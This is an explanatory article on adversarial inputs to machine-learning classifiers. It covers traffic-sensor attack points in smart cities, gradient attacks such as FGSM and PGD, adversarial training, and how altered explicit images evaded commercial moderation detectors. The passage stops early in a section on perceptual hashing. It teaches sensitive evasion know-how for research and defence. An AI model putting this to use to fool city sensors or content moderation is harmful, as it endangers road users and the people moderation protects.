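# Adversarial Inputs to Machine-Learning Classifiers in Connected Devices and Smart Cities

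## What an adversarial input is, and how a connected city uses classifiers

An adversarial input is data that someone has altered to make a trained machine-learning model give a wrong output. The data may be a photograph, a sentence, a network packet or the speed that a road sensor reports, and the alteration is often too slight for a person to notice. Much of the research literature calls this an "adversarial example". The problem matters to cities because they now use such models to make many small judgements, such as whether a camera image contains a stop sign, how fast traffic will move in half an hour, which approach to a junction should get the green light, and whether someone has hijacked a device on the network.

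The problem of adversarial inputs is older than modern neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of two decades of research, traces it to the mid-2000s, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that slight edits to a message could get it past a simple statistical spam filter. The problem drew wide attention only about ten years later, after Szegedy and colleagues made high-performing image classifiers fail with very small changes to the pictures.

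Researchers disagree on how broadly to define an adversarial input. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, include any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, even one made from scratch, such as a new spam image. Most work on images and sensors fits a narrower definition, in which the attacker alters a genuine input. Sending fabricated readings or reports to a system that treats them as genuine, such as the position of a vehicle that does not exist, is usually called false data injection.

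### How a classifier turns numbers into an answer

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a score for each category it can choose from. Its answer is the category with the highest score. A colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels is a list of 120,000 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. An hour of readings from a road sensor is a much shorter list.

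The function contains adjustable numbers called weights, and training sets them. Engineers supply inputs with known answers. For each input, the training program computes a loss, a number that grows as the scores favour a wrong answer. It then computes the gradient, the set of rates at which the loss would change as each weight changes. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process many thousands of times. The weights then stay fixed while the model is in use.

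An attacker can run the same calculation on the input. Take an invented classifier that labels a stretch of road congested or free-flowing from two readings: average speed in mph, and occupancy, the percentage of time that a vehicle is over the sensor. Suppose training has settled on this rule, where a score above zero means "congested":

congestion score = 3 − 0.1 × speed + 0.05 × occupancy

At 40 mph and 30% occupancy the score is 0.5, so the classifier labels the road "congested". The gradient with respect to the input is (−0.1, +0.05), so the attacker can lower the score by raising the speed reading or lowering the occupancy reading. Suppose the attacker can change each reading by at most 4. Changing only the speed lowers the score to 0.1, and changing only the occupancy lowers it to 0.3, so the road is still labeled congested in either case. Changing both lowers the score to −0.1, which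 flips the label.

An image has many thousands of inputs where this example has two, so each change can be far smaller and the sum still large enough. Real networks also curve, which means that a gradient holds only close to the input where the attacker computed it; most attack algorithms therefore take several small steps and recompute it each time. In general form, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y)$$

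Here *x* is the original input, *y* its correct answer, *f* the model, *L* the loss and δ the perturbation, the difference between the altered input and the original. The limit ε is the perturbation budget. Gilmer and colleagues found that nearly every paper they surveyed on defences against small perturbations set up the problem this way.

A traffic forecaster performs regression, meaning it outputs numbers instead of classes. The same attack applies because a forecast also has a loss, whose gradient can be taken with respect to the readings. There is no label to flip, so success is a matter of degree, commonly measured by the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the forecast's error in the units of the forecast. Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, gives an example from a freeway where the true speed was 68.1 mph. Lowering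 the readings on a five-sensor stretch and at its immediate neighbours by about 10 mph, from 68.7 to 58.6 mph, made an undefended model forecast 31 mph, an error of about 37 mph.

### What the attacker does and knows

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by criteria that include the stage at which they happen and the attacker's knowledge. The table largely follows its usage. The examples are invented and all concern a city that forecasts its traffic.

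| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation budget (ε) | The largest change the attacker may make to each input value | No speed reading moves by more than 5 mph |
| Evasion attack | An attack on a model already in use, through its inputs | Forged readings at 5 p.m. spoil the forecast for 5.30 |
| Poisoning | An attack that corrupts the data from which a model learns | Forged readings enter the archive on which the city trains its next forecaster |
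| White-box | The attacker knows the whole model and the true labels | A contractor has a copy of the forecaster and the recorded speeds |
| Grey-box | The attacker knows part of this | A tender document names the type of model, and the weights stay secret |
| Black-box | The attacker sees only inputs and outputs | Someone compares the traffic in the street with the city's public forecast |
| Surrogate model | A model the attacker trains to imitate the target, in order to design inputs on it | The attacker trains a forecaster at home on open traffic data |
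| Transfer | The tendency of an adversarial input made for one model to fool another | Readings designed on the home-made forecaster also mislead the city's |
| Adversarial training | Training a model on adversarial inputs with their correct answers | The city trains on forged readings paired with the speeds that really followed |
| Adaptive attack | An attack designed with knowledge of the defence it faces | The city rejects sudden jumps of 10 mph, so the attacker goes down 2 mph at a time |

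How well a laboratory result applies to a deployed system depends heavily on what the attacker knows. White-box attacks make strong assumptions about that knowledge, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that they are still worth studying because they test a model against the worst case. Wang, Ko and colleagues (2023) leave white-box attacks out of *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems*, their survey of systems that join computers to physical equipment, because attackers could seldom mount one there. A white-box result is best read as an estimate of the worst case, and the estimate is only as good as the attack algorithm used to produce it.

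Keeping a model secret gives limited protection. An attacker with a surrogate model needs no copy of the target and may never have to query it. An attacker who can query the target can estimate the gradient from its outputs, and according to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries against a classifier. City systems differ in whether they would accept that many chosen inputs from a stranger. A public image-recognition service does so by design, while a signal controller responds to whatever its sensors deliver.

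Defences also need scrutiny. The NIST taxonomy describes a methodology that Tramèr and colleagues used to design attacks against specific defences, and they got past 13 of them. Adversarial training is one of the few approaches that have held up reasonably well, though it usually makes the classifier somewhat less accurate on ordinary data.

### One reading on its way to a traffic light

Arizona DOT's page *TM01-Cities and Towns Infrastructure-Based Traffic Surveillance* describes a common arrangement in which traffic detectors and their supporting field equipment send data over a communications link to a traffic management centre. Some detectors also connect directly to a signal control system, so a reading can change a light without passing through the centre.

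An inductive loop is a coil of wire under the road that detects metal passing above it, such as a car. An attacker who targets the loop has to be near the road, but Zhang notes that electromagnetic interference can create or hide a detection without contact and at low power. Each additional sensor requires separate access, either physical or through the network, so Zhang considers it implausible that anyone could tamper with a fifth of a city's sensors. The attacker must also know which readings are plausible for the device. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a forged reading above an acid tank's maximum level would reveal the attack.

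Some systems count vehicles from the radio messages the vehicles send, which changes the access an attacker needs. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) considers an attacker who inflates the vehicle count on one approach to a junction. The attacker needs one compromised credential if a roadside node reports the total, or several invented vehicle identities if the system adds up individual messages. The attacker sees only that approach and the colour of the lights.

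The loop sends its reading to a gateway, a small computer in a roadside cabinet that gathers signals from several sensors and passes them on as counts or speeds. To alter data here, an attacker needs the key to the cabinet, a working password or a flaw in the software. One gateway may handle data from many sensors, so a single break-in can affect more of the model's input than tampering with one loop. Wang and colleagues point to older devices with weak security as an easy way in, now that operators connect formerly separate control networks to ordinary office networks.

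The next point of attack is the link to the centre, where an attacker needs a position on the network or within radio range. Encryption and authentication should stop an attacker who has only that, but they have not always been used. *Automated Road Traffic Congestion Detection and Alarm Systems* (2016) summarises a 2014 University of Michigan study that found US traffic lights exchanging data over unencrypted radio, on equipment that still had its default passwords. The finding is old and is weak evidence about any particular city today.

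The model may run in the cloud. *A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks* places it in the "middleware" layer of the Internet of Things (everyday equipment connected to a network), above the communications layer and below the user's applications. To tamper with data at this level, an attacker needs a cloud account, malicious software on the server, or an insider at the operator or a supplier. The tampered data can also poison the model if the operator later trains on the stored readings. In larger systems, the output of one model becomes the input of the next, which makes the source of an error harder to find.

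At the end of the chain, the result appears on an operator's screen or changes a traffic light. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDRC*, built a test system with physical roadside sensors, a computer running a model and a commercial signal controller, and ran it for just over nine hours at about one cycle per second. No operator could check readings at that pace. Someone with access to the controller could change the lights without the model making any mistake, so adversarial inputs are mainly useful to an attacker who can alter the sensor readings but cannot control the lights directly. Li and colleagues exclude ordinary break-ins to the controller and study only attacks on data travelling to it from the sensors. Such break-ins also have limits, because a separate hardware unit, described in the Michigan study, switches the junction to flashing red when it detects conflicting green lights.

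### Three meanings of "humans cannot see it"

Papers on adversarial inputs often describe the change as invisible to people. That description can refer to three different situations, and an attack that works in one may fail in another.

A change is **imperceptible** when it is too small for a person to notice even with the original alongside. Image researchers usually have this kind of change in mind, and they use ε as a rough proxy for what the eye can detect. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a whole picture by one pixel looks subtle to a viewer but is, for most images, a large perturbation by the usual mathematical measures. They also looked for a real product or service where an attacker would strictly need an imperceptible change, and found no compelling case.

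A change is **plausible** when a person or a monitoring program can see the altered value without flagging it as odd. Tables of numbers need this second notion because a reader can easily spot altered figures, as *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) shows with two patient records used to classify diabetes. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) therefore asks that an altered record stay statistically consistent with the rest of the data. On roads, a plausible change is a slowdown that builds up gradually and also affects neighbouring sensors. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) observes that a sudden change on one isolated road would be easy to detect. Plausible changes can be large, like the 10 mph cut in Zhang's example, which is obvious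 in the numbers but looks like the start of a traffic jam.

A change is **unwatched** when nobody looks at the data, or when the people who do would not object. Gilmer and colleagues describe a face-recognition gate with no guard, where a disguise only has to work on the machine. They also describe pirated broadcasts of boxing matches, which people crop or re-film to get past automatic copyright checks. Viewers notice the alteration but do not mind. Most sensor data in a city is unwatched because there is too much of it for people to check.

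Attackers outside the laboratory often don't try to make their changes subtle. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial inputs. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation.

Each kind of change needs a different check. A person who looks again still won't see an imperceptible change. A plausible change needs to be compared with other sensors or later events. If nobody is watching the input, a simple rule that rejects impossible values may be enough, but adding that rule gives the attacker a reason to make the next forgery plausible.

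## An image misclassified after a change the eye cannot see

The best-known adversarial inputs are photographs. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered pictures that AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, had labelled correctly. The changes were so slight that a viewer can hardly tell the two versions apart, but AlexNet labelled the altered pictures "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the distortion averaged 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

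The attack is white-box, and the attacker must be able to edit the image file after the camera has recorded it. For an image *x* and a wrong label *l* of the attacker's choosing, the aim is to find the smallest change *r* that produces that label:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The term to minimise is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The last condition keeps each of the *m* pixel values between black and white. This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a large network, so Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the target label. They then adjusted the weighting to find a small change that still produced the target label. The search succeeded for every network and every image they tried.

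Random changes do far less damage. Szegedy and colleagues also worked with MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They added so much random noise that the digits were hardly readable, and a classifier still got 51% of them right. Designed changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of the change, meaning which pixels get brighter and which get darker, matters much more than its size.

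The altered images also fooled networks they were not designed against, which was early evidence that such attacks transfer. Digits designed against a network with two layers of 200 units misled a network with two layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time. Digits designed against the smaller network misled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Larger random noise misled neither network. Both transfer rates were well below the 100% that each attack achieved against its own target.

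### The fast gradient sign method

The L-BFGS search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

The gradient has one entry for every pixel value, and the sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. A pixel value goes up by ε if increasing it would raise the loss, and down by ε if increasing it would lower the loss. The budget caps each value separately, so changing one value by less than ε does not allow a larger change to another. For a model whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, no other change within the budget raises the loss more.

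The usual illustration is a photograph of a panda, reproduced in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017). GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, labels the altered copy a gibbon. Goodfellow and colleagues set the size of the change, ε, at 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's scale is the smallest brightness step that an ordinary image file can store.

The method also worked on whole test sets. On CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels square in ten categories, an ε of 0.1 produced an error rate of 87%, and the network gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. These perturbations were much larger than the one applied to the panda image. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method was built for speed and does not look for the smallest change that works.

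### Why tiny changes add up

A simplified classifier shows why the attack is powerful. Suppose the input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, represented by 150,528 values between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each value by its own positive or negative weight and adds the results to get a score. The weights have an average magnitude of 0.01. The attacker can change each value by 1/255, a single brightness step.

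Changing one value moves the score by about 0.01/255, or 0.00004. If the attacker chooses every change to match the sign of its weight, all the movements point the same way and simply add up:

$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9$$

Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down. About half the movements raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. To find what is typically left over, write *s* for the size of one movement and *n* for the number of values, and consider the square of the total. It contains *n* terms equal to *s*², plus a cross term for every pair of movements. Two independent coin tosses agree as often as they differ, so the cross terms average out to zero. The average square is therefore *ns*², and the typical total is its square root:

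$$s\sqrt{n} = \tfrac{0.01}{255} \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.015$$

The aligned total is *ns* and the random total is *s*√*n*, so their ratio is √*n*, here about 388. This assumes all weights are equal in size, and the ratio is somewhat smaller if they vary. Random changes would have to shift each value by about 388 brightness steps to move the score by 5.9, but the whole range from black to white is only 255 steps.

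The same arithmetic explains why an engineer can test a classifier on noisy images for a long time without encountering the problem, because random noise almost never lines up with the weights.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Since the gradient of a real network holds only close to the original image, Kurakin and colleagues replaced the single step with several smaller ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their work on this approach, known as projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step has the form

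$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}), y))\big)$$

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, pulls any value that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge. Take a pixel value of 100 on the 0–255 scale, with ε = 8 and α = 2. The attack starts the value at a random point between 92 and 108, say 103. While the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. The other pixels are moving too, so the gradient at this one may later turn negative, and the value then comes down again.

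Mądry and colleagues tested whether projected gradient descent (PGD) misses image changes that would produce a much higher loss. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on individual test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do much better than PGD. The experiment doesn't rule out rare, isolated points where the loss is far higher.

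Having a reliable attack made it possible to train against it. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, with the budget ε applied to each pixel value, and the outer minimum is the defender's. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over images and their correct labels. In practice the training program repeats four steps:

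1. It takes a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. It runs PGD on each image against the network as it currently stands.
3. It computes the loss on the altered images, still paired with the correct labels.
4. It moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers this loss.

The program has to repeat the attack for every batch because perturbations designed for earlier weights may no longer be the worst ones. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, implies that step 4 reduces the worst-case loss if the attack finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition strictly holds for these networks, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

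Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a version that took less computation, training on handwritten digits altered by their one-step attack. This cut the error rate on adversarial inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel left the error rate at 86.2%, roughly as expected, because the effects of random changes tend to cancel out.

Mądry and colleagues found, however, that at larger budgets a network trained on one-step attacks can learn the narrow set of patterns those attacks produce and remain defenceless against PGD. A network they trained with PGD on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. It scored 56.1% against the one-step attack, so testing with that attack alone would have overstated its robustness by about ten percentage points. When they trained very small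 networks with PGD, the networks gave the same answer to every image.

Their tests also covered attackers who lack the network's weights. Adversarial inputs designed on an ordinarily trained surrogate barely reduced the robust network's accuracy, which stayed at 86.0%. Inputs designed on a separate, adversarially trained copy lowered it to 64.2%. An attacker who knows how the defender trained the model can therefore do much better than one who doesn't.

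### Rival explanations

Researchers still disagree about why trained networks have this weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute it to local linearity. Engineers build deep networks from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train, and an attack that treats the whole network as linear is enough to make it misclassify inputs. Earlier speculation had blamed the extreme complexity of deep networks, which might leave pockets of wrong answers among the right ones, but they replied that models without such complexity have the same weakness. A simple linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error after the fast gradient sign attack.

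This account works best for very small changes. Mądry and colleagues found that as perturbations grow, the damaging ones are less related to the gradient at the original image, and some even point against it. The account also explains only how many small weights can add up to a large effect, not why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit so easily.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) look for the cause in the data. They argue that photographs contain **non-robust features**, which are patterns that help predict the label but that people can't see and a small change can reverse. Training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well.

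"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers took a training image, such as a dog, and chose a new label for it, such as "cat". They changed the image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this to the whole training set, and the resulting pictures looked mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. When the new labels were chosen at random, the network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. Only the perturbations linked the pictures to their new labels, so they must have carried information that is also present in photographs of real cats.

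One objection is that the network may have learned from visible information, since Goh showed that a perturbation towards "cat" can also make the visible features very slightly more cat-like. Ilyas and colleagues also ran a version that is harder to explain this way. They reassigned the labels by a fixed rule, so that, for instance, every dog was labelled a cat. A network that learned from ears and tails would give wrong answers on normal photographs, but the trained network still got 43.7% right.

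"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" also describes a training set that kept only the features an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with considerable resistance to attack, which counts against any theory that blames the network's design or the training method alone. The paper's theory, that networks rely on fragile patterns in their training data, also explains why an attack made for one network often fools another. Two networks trained on similar photographs tend to pick up the same fragile patterns.

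Fragile features don't explain every adversarial input. Nakkiran constructed adversarial inputs that don't use them. These inputs don't transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them learns nothing that carries over to normal photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that fragile features are one sufficient cause. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) accepts that the features are useful predictors but leaves open why people miss them. Our eyesight may not be sharp enough, or we may be unable to take in fine patterns spread across a whole image.

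A third family of theories is based on **high-dimensional geometry**. An image with 150,528 values is a point in a space with that many dimensions, where everyday intuitions about distance and volume fail. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much of this space a network assigns to each category. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the network classified it as, say, a cat with more than 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied.

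For a standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the region of images assigned to a single category extended in over 130,000 of the 150,528 dimensions. Real photographs of a single category vary in about 20 dimensions. For CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, the figure was about 135,000, whether the caption described a bedroom or was gibberish. If the "cat" region extends in nearly every dimension, then any photograph of a dog lies very close to an image the network would classify as a cat. In a simplified model with 3,072 dimensions, the same number as CIFAR-10 images, the average squared distance from a random point to such a region fell from about 500 to about 50 as the region grew from a few dimensions to all 3,072.

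Salvatore and colleagues tested the idea on 18 networks. Networks whose categories filled fewer dimensions were harder to attack, and images lay further from the wrong categories. This is a correlation, so the low dimension could be a result of robustness rather than its cause. The size of the gap also depends on the measurement method. On CIFAR-10, one method gives 3,060 dimensions against about 10, while another, which is known to underestimate high values, gives at least 500 against about 20. Ilyas and colleagues had complained that earlier geometric theories often failed to match what networks do in practice. The newer measurements address part of that complaint, but they don't explain why training leaves the categories so large.

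These theories are compatible, and researchers continue to propose others, such as the one in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025). The relabelling experiment is the strongest single piece of evidence because Ilyas and colleagues changed the supposed cause and observed the effect. The practical difference between the theories, for a defender, is what needs fixing. If fragile features are the main cause, a more accurate network isn't necessarily safer, since those features contribute to its accuracy.

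### Whether the changes also sway people

Experiments show that people are not completely immune to adversarial images, though their supposed immunity is what makes these images interesting. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reviews several of these experiments. In 2018 Elsayed and colleagues found that images designed to fool ordinary networks can also mislead people, but only people who have little time to look. In 2023 Gaziv and colleagues used adversarially trained networks to design small changes to high-resolution photographs. These changes misled people more easily, and viewers may fail to identify the right category even with extra time.

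A likely reason is that an adversarially trained network can no longer rely on patterns people don't see. To fool it, an attacker has to change features people also use, such as outlines and shading.

Bartoldson and colleagues attacked their best CIFAR-10 network and showed people the images that had fooled it. From the answers, they estimated that people would agree with the original label on only about 90% of attacked images. They argue that the attack changed the other 10% or so enough that the original label no longer fitted. In one example, viewers no longer saw a horse in a picture that had originally shown one. The study was small and the images are only 32 pixels wide, so the figure may not hold for sharper photographs. Still, it suggests that a perfect score on this benchmark is the wrong goal, because a network could only reach it by giving some answers that people consider wrong.

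*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes another experiment, in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image. They did well above chance on most of the images. This shows that people can sometimes work out what misleads a machine, which is different from being misled themselves.

Making a network robust does not make it categorize images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reaches that conclusion with four adversarially trained ImageNet models and 17 other robust classifiers. Salvatore and colleagues likewise report that even the most robust networks they measured assign a vast number of images to a category in which no person would put them. They found signs of agreement with human perception only in the few categories that filled the fewest dimensions.

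### How robust image classifiers are now

Most researchers compare image defences on *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that tests each model with AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks, including improved versions of PGD and one attack that needs no gradients. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), when AutoAttack's creators re-tested more than 50 defended models, accuracy under attack was often more than ten percentage points lower than the original papers had reported. The leaderboard's organisers also invite adaptive attacks, in case new defences become tuned to AutoAttack.

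*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model for each image collection. CIFAR-100 uses the same small image format as CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.

| Images | Budget (ε) | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
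| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The most robust ImageNet model on the leaderboard misclassifies about 21% of photographs with no attacker present. An attacker allowed to change each value by less than 2% of its range can raise that to 38%. The average robust ImageNet model on the leaderboard misclassifies 53.3% under attack.

Part of the 12-point gap on unaltered ImageNet photographs arises because the best ordinary model has a different design and was trained on far more data. Bunzel therefore also compared robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. An operator using a robust model would accept this loss of accuracy even if no one ever attacked the system.

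Progress has slowed. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues set a CIFAR-10 record of 45.8%, measured with a weaker attack than later results. The record had reached about 71% before Bartoldson and colleagues raised it to 74% in 2024, and it is now 75.3%. The newest model on the leaderboard when Bunzel used it dated from 2024, so the lack of progress since then may partly reflect researchers turning to other problems.

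Computation is another obstacle. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that attacking each image with ten steps of PGD makes a training step take nine times as much computation. Training their best model to sort tiny pictures into ten categories took 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. From a series of smaller training runs, they projected that accuracy would level off near 90% as scale increased, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the day. That projection applies to the training methods of 2024, and a better method could change it. With larger photographs, researchers often use fewer attack steps to reduce the computation. *Generalist++* (2025) used three steps instead of ten on ImageNet.

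The leaderboard scores are a limited guide to how a street camera would perform under attack. They are upper limits on accuracy, because AutoAttack can miss a perturbation that exists. Certified defences avoid this problem by proving that none exists within the budget. The scores also apply only to the budget and kind of change tested. Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier stayed fairly accurate up to the ε used in its training, but its accuracy collapsed just beyond it. An attacker who puts a sticker on a sign need not stay within such limits. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the most damaging combination for each model, accuracy fell below that of random guessing.

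## Images and text that pass automated content moderation

Content moderation gives people an everyday reason to fool a classifier. Platforms that ban nudity, harassment or pictures of self-harm receive far more posts than their staff could review, so software checks them first and people review only some. Someone who wants to keep a banned picture or message online has to get it past the software and still make its meaning clear to the audience.

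### Two tools for checking images

An **unsafe-image detector** is an image classifier trained on permitted and banned pictures, so it can judge a photograph that nobody has reported. Yahoo's Open NSFW ("not suitable for work") model returns a score from 0 to 1. Yuan, Tang and colleagues explain in *Stealthy Porn* that a score below 0.2 suggests a safe picture and one above 0.8 an unsafe picture, and the operator decides how to treat scores in between. Google's SafeSearch returns a rating such as "very unlikely", "possible" or "very likely". Setting a lower threshold catches more banned pictures but also removes more permitted ones.

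A **perceptual hash** serves a different purpose, which is to recognise copies of pictures that someone has already identified as illegal or banned. It is a short string of bits that summarises how a picture looks. The cryptographic hashes that engineers use to check whether a file is intact change completely when a single pixel changes. A perceptual hash changes only gradually, so a resized or recompressed copy keeps nearly the same bits. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, describe several such algorithms. A common one, pHash, works in four steps:

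1. It converts the picture to shades of grey, blurs it and shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels.
2. It applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine.
3. It keeps the strengths of 64 broad patterns and discards the fine detail, which resizing and blurring affect most.
4. It writes a 1 for each of the 64 numbers that is above their median and a 0 for each of the others.

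Facebook's PDQ algorithm follows a similar plan and produces 256 bits. To check a new picture *X*, the system computes its hash *h*(*X*) and counts the bits that differ from each hash in the database. It flags the picture if the count *d* is at or below a threshold *T* for any stored image *X*ᵢ:

$$d\big(h(X),\,h(X_i)\big) \le T$$

With a threshold of 6, for instance, a resized copy whose hash differs from the stored one by 3 bits is a match, but an unrelated photograph whose hash differs by 30 bits is not. Jain and colleagues cite hash databases of 47.2 million entries at the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and 250,000 at an industry body that tracks terrorist material.

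### Five unsafe-image detectors under attack

Bethany, Seong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Targeted Obfuscation of Adversarial Unsafe Images*, tested five detectors on 50 strongly explicit photographs. Four were commercial services from Clarifai, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which return only their results to customers. The fifth was Yahoo's model, which anyone can download. The researchers designed every altered picture using a surrogate, a small network trained on ImageNet's everyday categories, and relied on the alterations to fool the five detectors too.

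The services report results in different forms, so the researchers counted a detection as a score above 0.8 from Clarifai, a score above 0.9 from Amazon or Yahoo, "true" from Microsoft, or "likely" or "very likely" from Google. The table shows the share of pictures each service detected. Square Attack searches for a harmful change by trial and error, without using gradients.

| Alteration | Clarifai | Yahoo | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Average |
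|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 84% | 90% | 96% | 90% | 88% |
| Square Attack | 22% | 6% | 50% | 68% | 76% | 44% |
| Square Attack and blur | 4% | 4% | 74% | 94% | 76% | 50% |
| AutoAttack | 22% | 56% | 84% | 90% | 88% | 68% |

Four of the researchers examined every altered picture and agreed that all were still recognisably explicit. According to the paper's introduction, over 60% of the altered images fully evaded detection, but the detailed results don't support that figure as an average. The detectors missed 56% of pictures after Square Attack, 50% after Square Attack with blur and 32% after AutoAttack. They had already missed 12% of the unaltered pictures.

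The averages also hide large differences between services. Clarifai's and Yahoo's detectors failed on most altered pictures, while Microsoft's and Google's still caught at least two-thirds in every test. With 50 pictures, Google's drop from 90% to 88% under AutoAttack is a difference of one picture. Blur restored most of Microsoft's and Amazon's performance, presumably because it smoothed away the designed pattern, but it made Clarifai's results worse. Some of the lost performance may therefore be due to poor image quality rather than the attack's design.

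An attacker with access to the model does much better. Bethany and colleagues also trained their own detector of explicit images, which was right 93.3% of the time on unaltered pictures. Running AutoAttack directly against it reduced that figure to zero. The commercial services performed better partly because the attacker had no access to their models, and attacks built on a surrogate trained to recognise nudity might have transferred better than those built on a general one. The paper appeared three years ago and the services may have changed since, so the table shows how they performed then.

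The same team built a defence called uGuard, which separates a picture into broad shapes and fine detail. It then rebuilds the fine detail, where most of the perturbation is thought to be, from patterns learned on clean images. A classifier trained partly on attacked pictures labels the result. This detector caught 84.1% of explicit pictures altered with AutoAttack, an attack not used in its training, and 90.1% of unaltered ones.

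These tests did not include an adaptive attack, and Bethany and colleagues claim only that uGuard suits known attacks. They also report that it neutralised 91.5% of 1,020 pictures collected from the internet. This figure measures how often uGuard covered the harmful part of pictures it had already detected, so it provides little evidence about evasion. Covering that part is still useful to moderators and police officers who have to examine such images.

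### Altering a picture until its hash no longer matches

Perceptual hashing became controversial when companies and governments proposed to run it on people's phones. On services with end-to-end encryption, such as WhatsApp, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the platform can't check pictures on its servers. Under **client-side scanning**, the phone computes the hash before it encrypts the picture, and if the hash matches, the system can report the user or share the picture for review.

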